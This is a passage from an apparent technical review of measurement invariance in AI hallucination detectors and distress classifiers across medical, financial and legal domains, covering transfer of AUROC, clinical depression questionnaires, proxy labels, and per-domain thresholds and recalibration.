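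Finding different neurons in each domain also does not prove that the causes of error differ. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of all the neurons in either set appeared in both. This is probably because many neurons carry the same information, so a detector can use one set or another. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four models answering medical questions. Detectors that used 500 randomly chosen neurons came within 0.007 of the AUROC of those that used selected neurons. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, switching off the hallucination neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so these neurons do little to cause the errors they help to predict.

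Transfer can fail even when the domain stays the same. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann with detectors trained on true and false statements of fact. The detectors' accuracy fell by roughly 20% when the statements contained negations. If a small change of wording can reduce accuracy this much, a detector's failure to transfer between law and finance, where the whole task changes, is poor evidence about those two domains in particular.

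Azizian and colleagues tested detectors on seven question sets. Detectors trained on any of three sets of general factual questions worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics did not transfer well. Training on six sets did not solve the problem for the seventh. However, a detector trained on all seven, including the one used for testing, did almost as well as one specialised for that set. A company could therefore try training one detector on labelled examples from the hospital, the bank and the law firm, although its scores might still have a different zero point in each.

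Some research suggests that part of the signal is general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles conflicting results by proposing that models represent truth in several ways, some specific to a domain and some common to all. A detector would then transfer well if it happened to learn one of the common representations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. Detectors for the largest current models may therefore transfer better than those for small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

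### When scores shift between subjects

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three scores that need no training. All three come from the internal state of a model as it processes an answer. The hidden score, for example, is

hidden score = (1/m) × Σ log λ

where m is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and the values of λ measure how far the model's representations of those tokens spread out in different directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread, and the attention score measures how much each token draws on itself instead of earlier tokens. A higher value is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

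The researchers wrote numerical answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They then changed some of the answers by varying amounts. For the largest errors, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Maths | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
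| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Different scores work best in different subjects. The attention score also does worse on the combined set than on any single subject, because it varies more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A correct answer in one subject can therefore score higher than a wrong answer in another. This shifted zero point affects AUROC only when the domains are pooled.

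The scores also respond to different faults. Matrix entropy almost perfectly identified answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers. The hidden score almost always rated these answers lower than correct ones, giving an AUROC of 0.03. If a bank's chatbot mostly made arithmetic mistakes and a law firm's mostly contradicted itself, a rise in the hidden score could mean more errors at the bank but fewer at the law firm.

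Yeats and colleagues largely removed the shift between subjects by comparing each answer with its neighbours. They calculated the score again after adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, and then used

normalised score = (score − average of the six) / standard deviation of the six

For the smallest errors, comparing each answer with close alternatives raised the AUROC on the combined set from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. The best previous result for such errors in any one subject was 0.88, so the comparison must also be better at finding errors, in addition to aligning the subjects. The method could suit a drug dose or a reported figure, but it is harder to see what the six nearest alternatives to a legal holding would be.

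### Dangerous advice and false statements

A "hallucination risk" score could measure the chance that an answer is false or the harm it would do if somebody acted on it. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) measured something close to each in the same medical answers.

Three language models scored harm by rating six kinds of risk-bearing language from 0 to 5, including treatment instructions, doses, and unhedged claims. The highest rating became the overall score. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin rates 5 and suggesting a saline rinse rates 1, whether or not the advice is correct. For factual quality, doctors had listed the claims that a good answer must include. Doshi calculated the share of these claims that the answer did not support, and calls it the hallucination rate.

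Six models each answered 50 patient questions, producing 300 answers. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.065 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.05). Doshi infers that they measure independent aspects of safety.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hallucination rate counts omissions. An answer that said only "ask your doctor" would have a high hallucination rate and a low risk score, while one that invented a dose could score high on both. The first pattern lowers the correlation and the second raises it, so they might cancel out. The judges also agreed only moderately about overall risk, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and random error in their scores would push the correlation towards zero.

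The definitions give a better reason to think there are two constructs. A correct statement about a drug's dose can be dangerous to a patient who should not take the drug, while a false statement about who discovered it is usually harmless. Doshi's harm measure is nevertheless called the Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score. Doshi (2026) introduced an earlier version in *Beyond Accuracy* and states there that it does not assess medical correctness. A hospital that bought a detector because of that name could easily expect it to find false statements.

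The total can also hide what kind of danger an answer poses. All six models had similar average risk scores, between 1.24 and 1.43. But two of the three medically trained models made more serious unhedged claims than the general models they were paired with, and fewer risky mentions of high-alert drugs such as insulin. A bank would need a different rubric, perhaps with an item for instructions to buy or sell, and a 3 on its scale might not represent the same level of risk as a 3 on the hospital's.

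### Detectors that hold up better

Some detectors keep working when moved to a new domain. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) describes a detector trained on text about clinical trials, with an AUROC of 0.95. It scored 0.96 on synthetic paragraphs about medical disorders. The paper calls this a completely different medical domain, but both are healthcare, so the result does not show that the detector would work in a bank. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.808 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, after fine-tuning PubMedBERT, a model already trained on biomedical papers. This was the paper's most effective way of adapting a detector, which suggests that prior training on a field's language helps.

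*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader detector. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question about a text. The researchers tested it on 44 benchmarks of ten kinds of failure, six of which check answers against a source. With one generic question and no training on the benchmarks, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886 over the 31 benchmarks where they could calculate it. Its probabilities carried over less well. Their median calibration error was 0.168, compared with 0.074 expected by chance, because Jev's average probability did not match each benchmark's base rate. The paper recommends choosing a new threshold from ten labelled examples.

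Their medians cover every kind of failure, so the figures for hallucination alone may differ. But a detector that ranks well and gives poorly matched probabilities has a much less serious problem than the one Vaddi and Vaddi found. Even an invariant detector could have this problem, because base rates differ between benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues compared several checkers on four datasets of answers with sources. The checkers included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they asked to judge each answer, and a smaller model that they fine-tuned. The base rates and false positive rates in the table follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they published for Claude.

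| Dataset | Base rate | Judge's recall | Judge's false positive rate | Judge's F1 | Fine-tuned model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 87% | 24% | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 86% | 21% | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| Dolly | 43% | 66% | 27% | 0.651 | not tested |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 82% | 29% | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The judge's F1 is about a quarter lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but its recall and false positive rate are almost the same. Nearly all of the drop comes from RAGTruth's lower base rate of hallucinations, so a reader who looked only at F1 would wrongly conclude that the judge had failed to transfer. Its lower recall on Dolly is a real difference in performance, though harder cases could explain it.

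The fine-tuned model's near-perfect result on HaluEval has another cause. A language model wrote that dataset's hallucinations on request, while the other three datasets contain errors that models made naturally, and deliberate errors seem to have a recognisable style. Cho and colleagues also inserted their financial errors on purpose, while Das and colleagues studied natural errors in legal answers. If a detector scores differently on the financial and legal benchmarks, the difference could therefore come from the domain, from how the errors arose, or from both.

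Detectors also did worse on longer sources in TRIVIA+. The judge's F1 was 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. A court judgment is usually much longer than a patient leaflet, so length alone could make a detector do worse in law. None of these studies tests one detector on the same task with medical, financial and legal sources.

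### What a failed transfer leaves open

A detector whose AUROC falls to 0.556 in a new domain barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones there, so no threshold will make it useful. If all its scores had only shifted up or down by the same amount, a new threshold could correct the problem.

A detector's failure in a new domain is not a good reason to think that hallucination itself is different there. Suppose a bank's chatbot tends to use round numbers when it invents figures. A detector trained at the bank could learn to treat round numbers as suspicious and be useless for legal answers that contain no numbers, even though an unsupported claim is the same problem in both places. Vaddi and Vaddi offer three possible reasons for their result: models may store knowledge about each domain in different places, reason about each differently, or be overconfident in different ways. They acknowledge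 that their data cannot settle the matter. All three reasons concern how language models produce errors, and none requires a different definition of an error.

Successful transfer also does not prove that a detector measures hallucination. A detector that responded to answer length would transfer well between any two domains where wrong answers were longer, without measuring hallucination in either.

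A more informative experiment would use the same task in all three domains. Chatbots could answer questions using medical, financial and legal documents of similar length, and experts could mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. Each domain would need at least two separate collections of documents, to show how much performance falls when only the collection changes. If moving a detector between two hospital collections lowered its AUROC by 0.15, and moving it from a hospital to a bank lowered it by 0.20, the change of domain would account for only about 0.05. The experts could also rate how serious each error was. Analysts could use the logistic regression for differential item functioning to test whether the detector gives equally serious errors the same scores in all three domains.

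## Distress classifiers checked against clinical scales and human judgement

Distress detectors are more like psychometric tests than other safety classifiers are, because distress is a property of a person. A policy violation is a property of a text, and a hallucination is a property of an answer and its source. Clinicians also have well-tested questionnaires for some forms of distress, so researchers can check a detector against users' own answers instead of relying only on experts' readings of the text. They first have to decide what the detector's score should represent.

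### Symptoms, danger, upset and vulnerability

| What a distress score may stand for | Example | Possible reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | Two weeks of low mood and poor sleep | A questionnaire or diagnostic interview |
| Suicide risk | A plan, and tablets in the cupboard | A clinician's risk assessment |
| Momentary upset | Fury at a declined bank card | A rating of the message |
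| Vulnerability | Mortgage arrears or a court case | Account or court records |

A bank customer who has missed three mortgage payments and cannot sleep is vulnerable and has one possible symptom of depression, but may not be at risk of suicide. Someone who has planned an overdose for weeks may write about it calmly. If a single score combines vulnerability, symptoms of depression, suicide risk and emotional tone, it could mostly reflect symptoms in a hospital and money trouble in a bank.

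The meanings of distress also cover different lengths of time. A questionnaire about the past two weeks is a poor way to check a score for momentary upset, because a customer whose card was declined may feel fine an hour later. Vulnerability is closer to the formative constructs discussed earlier, since debt, bereavement and a court case need not share a cause.

### A depression questionnaire in six ethnic groups

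The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The symptoms are those in the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017), in *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, analysed the answers of 23,182 people in Amsterdam. The participants were of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin. The researchers ran a multiple-group factor analysis separately for men and women, adding one constraint at a time:

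| Constraint added | CFI, men | RMSEA, men | CFI, women | RMSEA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.058 | 0.987 | 0.066 |
| Equal loadings | 0.987 | 0.060 | 0.981 | 0.071 |
| Equal thresholds | 0.987 | 0.051 | 0.981 | 0.062 |
| Equal noise | 0.985 | 0.050 | 0.979 | 0.058 |

Every chi-square test rejected the added constraint, as expected with so many people. But no step lowered CFI by more than 0.006 or raised RMSEA by more than 0.005, so the questionnaire met the usual standard for strict invariance. The researchers also used a separate regression to test each question for differential item functioning (DIF) and found none that met their criterion.

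The groups' scores still differed greatly. For example, 8.5% of women of Dutch origin and 26.4% of women of Turkish origin scored above 9, the cutoff for depressed mood. Because strict invariance held, Galenkamp and colleagues attribute such gaps to real differences in depression, which makes this a case of impact without DIF.

The evidence is limited because only 28% of the people invited took part, and the single-factor model fitted well by both measures only after the researchers allowed for extra correlations between three pairs of questions. Both tests would also have missed a tendency to give higher answers to all nine questions. Still, a second study, *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, supports the result. It analysed survey responses from 6,054 people in four countries and found higher average depression in Spain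 and Italy than in Britain and Ireland, but no evidence of DIF.

The CES-D, another common depression questionnaire, has a clear fault in its item "I had crying spells". According to *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, men and women with little depression answer it alike, but severely depressed women report crying more often than equally depressed men. This is non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF), and a distress classifier that relied on mentions of crying might reproduce it. Simulated respondents would be a poor way to check for this. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* had four language models answer the CES-D as men and women, and the resulting DIF did not match the human pattern.

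### Questionnaires given to patients

*Evaluating context effects on PHQ-8 somatic item scores* (Hu, Carrier and colleagues, 2026) identified five studies of differential item functioning (DIF) related to medical illness in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. DIF occurs when equally depressed people with and without an illness tend to answer a question differently. None of the studies found DIF in the questions about bodily symptoms that meaningfully affected the total score. Such DIF could make the questionnaire overstate depression in hospital patients, who may sleep badly or feel exhausted because of their illness.

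DIF might have been absent because patients left out symptoms that they blamed on their illness. To test this, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned 851 people with scleroderma, a disease that often causes fatigue and poor sleep, to one of two versions of the PHQ-8, which omits the question about suicide and self-harm. One group answered the questions on sleep, fatigue and appetite separately, with no sign that they were about depression. The groups' average totals on these three questions differed by only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.38), so knowing that the questions were about depression does not seem to explain the absence of DIF.

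The finding does not extend to every scale or illness. *Rasch analyses of the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology Self-Report* compared patients with neurodegenerative disease and patients with major depression whose total scores were in the same range. Four of eight items showed differential item functioning (DIF). The neurodegenerative group reported more trouble with sleep and movement, and less sadness and self-criticism. Recruitment may explain part of this difference, because the study of neurodegenerative disease had excluded people with a history of major depression.

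Recruitment setting had a larger effect in *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, which tested a ten-item questionnaire for older people. Eight items showed differential item functioning (DIF) between clinical and community participants, compared with four between the sexes and three between age groups. The AUROC was 0.861 in the community and 0.695 in clinics. The paper attributes that gap to different kinds of patient (a spectrum effect), not to measurement bias. That is possible, but bias is hard to rule out when eight of the ten items showed DIF.

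A company cannot assume that a scale validated across ethnic groups will work the same way in a hospital and a bank. A questionnaire does have the advantage that everyone answers the same questions, while a classifier has to work with whatever people write.

### Labels taken from forums and self-reports

Few datasets contain both people's writing and their clinical assessments, so developers have often used proxy labels. They may treat everyone who posts in a depression forum as depressed, or search for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a Reddit dataset labelled using such statements, with 9,921 users in the depressed group and 107,316 in the comparison group.

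Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested proxy labels for schizophrenia. They trained one classifier on followers of a schizophrenia charity's Twitter account, one on people who reported a diagnosis, and one on people whose reports clinicians had judged genuine. Each worked well on held-out data with the same kind of label but poorly on 88 diagnosed patients. The classifier trained on followers did worst, which is unsurprising because carers and professionals also follow charities. But the patients' histories averaged about 112,000 posts, compared with fewer than 4,400 in each proxy group, so differences in the data may explain some of the failure.

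The practice has continued. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticises it, noting that self-reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, report F1 scores of roughly 93% to 99% and take them as support for their datasets. Such high scores show that a model can reproduce the labels, which Ernala and colleagues' classifiers could also do.

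Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, found one reason why forum labels can be easy to reproduce. In their Reddit data, 69.3% of the posts from an anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of conditions from every post and tested the models again, F1 for anxiety fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. It fell most for a small language model fine-tuned on the forum labels and least for a large commercial model with no such training.

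Some of the drop may be legitimate, since "my anxiety is unbearable" is evidence of distress. But patients probably name their conditions more often than people writing to a bank about arrears. If so, a classifier that depends on those names would give bank customers lower scores than equally anxious patients.

The relationship between language and depression can also differ between groups. MLO's *Analysis of social media language using AI models predicts depression severity* reports on a study of 868 Black and white participants, in which more severe depression was associated with greater use of "I", "me" and "my" among white participants but not among Black participants. Models predicted depression from Facebook posts well when trained and tested on white participants, but poorly when trained and tested on Black participants. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the words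 that help predict depression in one group help little in the other.

### Clinical criteria applied to a single post

Severity labels can share a name but differ in meaning. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested three language models on two Reddit datasets that label the severity of depression. DepSign draws on mental-health forums, including one for depression. DepSeverity contains posts from an older stress dataset, which came from forums on subjects such as relationships, domestic violence and homelessness, but included no depression forum.

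Annotators labelled almost the same share of posts as severe in DepSign (7%) and DepSeverity (8%). But the two larger models found an average of 2.3 depressive symptoms per post in DepSign and fewer than 0.5 in DepSeverity. Part of this gap comes from milder posts, because 73% of DepSeverity's posts carry its lowest label. The rest may reflect what annotators counted as severe. Someone fleeing a violent partner, for example, could be very vulnerable without describing any symptom of depression.

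The setting even helps to predict DepSeverity's labels. A model that used the stress dataset's other fields, but not the post's text, agreed with the severity labels better than any of the language models prompted directly (a weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.22 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Chen's comparison favours the model without the text, because it was trained on labelled examples and the language models were not. Even so, a classifier trained on such labels could learn to score a person's situation.

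Chen also had the models mark which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms each post mentioned, and classified a post as severe if it mentioned at least five, the number that the DSM-5 requires for a major depressive episode. With the smallest model, this rule missed 47 of the 50 severe posts in DepSign. A post may mention only one or two symptoms, whereas a clinician asks about all of them. The models marked a symptom as definitely absent in at most 0.54% of judgments, and usually the post did not mention it. A short message to a bank would contain even less evidence, so counting symptoms would understate distress most in the shortest messages.

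Labels from trained readers are still an improvement on forum membership. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked the nine symptoms sentence by sentence. Classifiers can also do reasonably well against clinical references. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined results for 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.69 with clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 with self-report questionnaires. The two figures come from different studies, so the gap may be due to differences in the texts or models as well as in the reference.

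### Self-harm in text written by language models

Distress classifiers usually learn from human-written text, but a company may also run them on a chatbot's replies. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums. They labelled every post from the forum about suicide as self-harm and every post from the forum for teenagers as harmless. A language model then paraphrased the test posts.

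| | Original posts | Paraphrased posts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 69.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% |

Paraphrasing seems to have made the detector worse at separating the two kinds of post. If it had lowered every score by the same amount, false positives should have become rarer too, but they did not. A lower threshold would catch the missed posts only by adding false positives.

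Zhang and Ren conclude that the detector treats human and machine text differently even when the meaning is the same. Their evidence that the meaning is the same is a similarity score, which was above 0.8 for more than 98% of the pairs of originals and paraphrases. But one of their examples scored 0.91 even though the paraphrase dropped the writer's statements about feeling alone and being ignored. Some paraphrases may therefore have been less severe than the originals. Without severity ratings for both versions, we can't tell how much of the 26-point fall comes from style.

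They also tested the detector on 20,000 prompts and replies from an internal log, where recall was 36% and precision 30%. The published rates imply that only 89 of these texts involved self-harm. With so few positives, the detector's original recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 20%, so the low precision is not evidence that the detector failed to transfer, but the drop in recall is. The cause of that drop is uncertain because the log differs from Reddit in subject, type of writer and labelling. Five people read each log entry, and the researchers kept only the entries on which all five agreed.

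Adding false alarms from the log to the training data as a separate category raised recall on the log to 93% and precision to 82%. A company could do the same with harmless texts from its hospital and bank, but would then have to repeat any comparison between the two.

### The same people on Facebook and in text messages

Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, studied adults over 50 on two social networks. Negative language was associated with a history of depression among 210 Bluesky users, but the researchers found no clear association with depression among 688 Reddit users. Because the two groups were different people, the difference in results may come from how people write on each network or from who uses it.

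*Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) studied 120 people who shared both their Facebook posts and their text messages. They also completed the PHQ-9 and questionnaires on stress and life satisfaction. Because the same people wrote both sets of text, differences in age, personality or questionnaire scores could not explain any difference between the two settings.

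The researchers applied eight models trained on Facebook posts to both kinds of text. Five used word and topic counts, and three used numerical representations from a language model. These are the correlations with the questionnaires:

| | Word counts, Facebook | Word counts, texts | Language model, Facebook | Language model, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
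| Life satisfaction | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stress | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

None of these six differences between Facebook and text messages was statistically significant. Only the two models that estimated age and gender did significantly worse on text messages. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* cites the study as evidence that equivalence between platforms can hold.

With 120 people, a fall in correlation from 0.25 to 0.08 could easily be real, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. Treating the two correlations as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference of −0.08 to 0.42, which includes both no change and a complete loss of useful information.

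Equal correlations also cannot show that the scores have the same zero point. Suppose a classifier gives three people with PHQ-9 totals of 4, 10 and 16 scores of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on Facebook, and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 in their text messages. The correlation with the PHQ-9 is perfect in both settings, but a threshold of 0.7 flags the third person on Facebook and nobody in text messages. Correlations would not reveal a difference in the unit of measurement either, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

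Liu and colleagues give a reason to suspect such a shift. Contractions such as "i'm" and "i'll" strongly influenced the depression estimates from text messages, while words such as "family" and "sick" mattered more on Facebook. People use contractions in text messages for reasons unrelated to depression. The study's data would allow a direct comparison of each person's two scores, which would reveal any shift, but the paper reports only the correlations.

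A shift in scores would still need interpreting, because the same person may write differently to different readers. Someone may tell friends about their despair but send the bank only a brief question about a payment. A low score for the bank message understates the person's distress, but it may be right for the distress expressed in the message. The PHQ-9 is therefore a suitable criterion only for a classifier meant to measure the person's state, and a classifier of expressed distress has to be checked against readers' ratings of the text.

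### How often clinicians disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an idea of how rare serious cases are. The company estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages showed signs of three problems:

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
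| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect such estimates. A later update from OpenAI concerns risk that becomes clear only from signals spread across several messages. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss some of this risk, probably more often where people reveal their troubles gradually.

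If 0.05% of messages are relevant, a researcher would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 relevant ones. Reading only flagged messages would be quicker but leave out every case the classifier missed. A better approach is to sample messages from all levels of the classifier's score, take more from the higher levels, and weight the results to match the original mix of scores.

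Experts then have to judge the texts, and they often disagree. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses for OpenAI, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether each response was desirable, so the figure does not measure how reliably experts rate a user's distress. In DepSign, a closer example, two experts labelling depression in posts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69.

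Suppose, though, that clinicians judging distress agreed about as often as OpenAI's reviewers. If their errors are independent and equally common for distressed and other texts, each clinician would be right about 85% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of the hospital texts under review and 5% of the bank texts show distress, and that the classifier is invariant, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both domains. Among texts that the clinicians label as distressed, it would flag:

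| Clinicians per text | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 25% |
| Three, by majority | 73% | 43% |
| Five, by majority | 82% | 61% |
| Perfect labels | 90% | 90% |

Real distress is rare in the bank texts, so when only one clinician labels each text, most of those labelled as distressed are the clinician's mistakes. This makes the classifier seem to miss far more distress in the bank. Even with five clinicians per text, a gap of 21 points remains. Researchers therefore need to estimate how reliable the labels are in each domain and allow for it in the analysis. Otherwise they may try to fix a classifier that was working properly.

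### Distress in banks and legal aid

These studies ran classifiers on social media posts, text messages, clinical material or chatbot logs. None compares distress scores for messages sent to a bank or a legal aid service with scores for messages sent to a hospital. Their results on forum labels and missing symptoms suggest how a classifier might make mistakes in those settings, but not how often.

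A company could extend Liu and colleagues' design by recruiting people who use more than one of its customers' services. For example, a patient in debt could share the messages they sent to the hospital and the bank over the same two weeks, then complete the PHQ-9. After the company removed obvious clues such as account numbers, clinicians could rate the distress expressed in each message without knowing which service received it. The PHQ-9 would show whether the classifier's scores understate a person's depression in one setting, and the clinicians' ratings would show whether the classifier missed distress in the messages or the person expressed less of it there. The bank would need a separate measure of vulnerability, such as missed payments, because a customer can be months behind on a mortgage and score zero on the PHQ-9.

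## What it costs to assume equal meaning, and what recalibration can repair

A company can skip all these tests and compare raw scores from its hospital, bank and law firm. Nobody seems to have measured how much error this causes with medical, financial and legal text. The closest estimate is for social media, from *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, an October 2026 paper by Asad Ikram and Ella Haig. They set out a six-step protocol for comparing sentiment on different platforms and simulate the errors that analysts make if they skip it.

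The idea comes from survey research. People answer the same question differently by telephone, on paper and face to face, so survey researchers show that the measurements are equivalent before treating a difference between these modes as real. Ikram and Haig likewise treat Twitter/X, Reddit, YouTube and Quora as modes. A patient portal, a bank's chat window and a legal research tool probably differ even more, because people use them for different purposes.

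### Six steps, from platforms to domains

| Step | On social media | For a distress classifier in a hospital, a bank and a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divergence | Compare sentiment in comments about the same event over the same days | Compare scores for messages about the same subject, such as an unpaid medical bill |
| 2. Reliability | On each platform, measure how much human coders disagree with each other and with the classifier | Have the same clinicians rate messages from all three domains, and measure both kinds of disagreement in each |
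| 3. Invariance and DIF | Test whether the emotion and sentiment labels work alike on every platform | Test the category scores or rubric items |
| 4. Adjustment | Allow for the event and for how soon after it people commented | Allow for the subject, the length of the message and its place in the conversation |
| 5. Linking | Put the platforms on a common scale, using the events as anchors | Use texts that experts rate as equally severe |
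| 6. Simulation | Estimate the error from skipping the other steps | Repeat with differences as large as those found in step 3 |

The first step only establishes that there is a difference to explain, since opinion may really differ between platforms.

Ikram and Haig set several rules that limit their freedom to choose a convenient result. They fixed a list of fifteen British economic events before counting any comments. They will drop a platform from a comparison if it has fewer than 50 comments in the 48 hours around an event, or fewer than 200 in two weeks. They will also repeat the sentiment tests with a second classifier trained on unrelated labels. If only one classifier shows a difference between platforms, they will attribute it to that classifier rather than the platforms. A company could apply the same rule when comparing its domains.

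Linking is the hardest step to apply to safety classifiers. Ikram and Haig's link assumes that users of every platform feel the same about an event on average. If they don't, the link removes the real difference in opinion along with the measurement error. A company that assumed patients and bank customers were equally distressed by unpaid bills would remove the difference its risk officer wants to know about. Linking with expert-rated texts avoids this assumption.

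### The wrong sign on a quarter of days

In the simulation, true sentiment is the same on every platform. It drops after an event and then gradually recovers. Each platform shifts expressed sentiment by its own amount, adds noise, and applies its own cutoffs for negative, neutral and positive labels. The platforms' shares of the comments also drift slightly. A naive index averages the raw labels from all platforms. An adjusted index first reverses each platform's measurement function, the rule that turns true sentiment into labels.

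Over 500 runs of 60 days each, the naive index had the wrong sign on 13.8 days on average, reporting positive sentiment when the truth was negative or the reverse. The adjusted index had the wrong sign on 0.8 days. The naive index's error grew quickly with the spread between the platforms' measurement functions:

| Spread, relative to the main simulation | Days with the wrong sign, out of 60 |
|---|---|
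| None | 0.8 |
| One quarter | 1.8 |
| One half | 4.5 |
| The same | 13.8 |
| One and a half times | 42.9 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the error on real platforms. Ikram and Haig did not base the settings on real data, and the results depend on how close true sentiment is to zero. When they moved the starting level of true sentiment from 0.1 to −0.1, the naive index never had the wrong sign. The naive index also overstated the drop after the event by about an eighth, but this error remained when all platforms had the same measurement function, because it came from treating three categories as numbers.

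The adjusted index used the true measurement functions. Analysts working with real text have to estimate these functions, so the adjustment will work less well. Ikram and Haig have not yet applied the full protocol to real data.

A company's pooled scores can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the classifier adds 0.2 to every legal score, and legal messages grow from 10% to 30% of the total. The pooled average rises by 0.04 even if nobody is more distressed. Comparisons between domains can also reverse. If patients' true scores average 0.1 higher than those of a law firm's users, the extra 0.2 makes the law firm's users score 0.1 higher than the patients.

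### A separate threshold for each domain

The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold for each domain, and there is good evidence that a threshold chosen on one kind of data can fail on another. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate was 5% to 6% on new examples from the same benchmark, but 17% to 20% on a different one. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies was applied to new tasks and document formats, where it flagged 8% of harmless replies from one model and 36% from another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a guardrail whose confidence threshold was meant to let it decide at least 80% of cases without human help. It decided only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks.

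Resetting a classifier's threshold with a few labels from the new domain can greatly improve its performance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested guardrails on cases from 20 regulatory domains. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.16 at its original threshold and 0.80 with thresholds chosen from ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating cases. Llama Guard 3 improved from 0.27 to 0.58. It remained lower because it is less able to rank violations above compliant cases, and changing the threshold does not affect that ranking.

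A new threshold also leaves the scores unchanged. If a company gives the law firm a threshold of 0.9 to offset the extra 0.2 in its scores, the firm's flags become comparable with the hospital's, but its average score does not. The company must also decide what the thresholds should equalise, because thresholds that give every domain the same false positive rate will usually give them different recall. Equalising either one does not guarantee that equally severe cases are treated equally.

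### Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of texts at that score that have the problem. A common method fits a separate logistic curve in each domain d:

log odds of the problem = a_d + b_d × score

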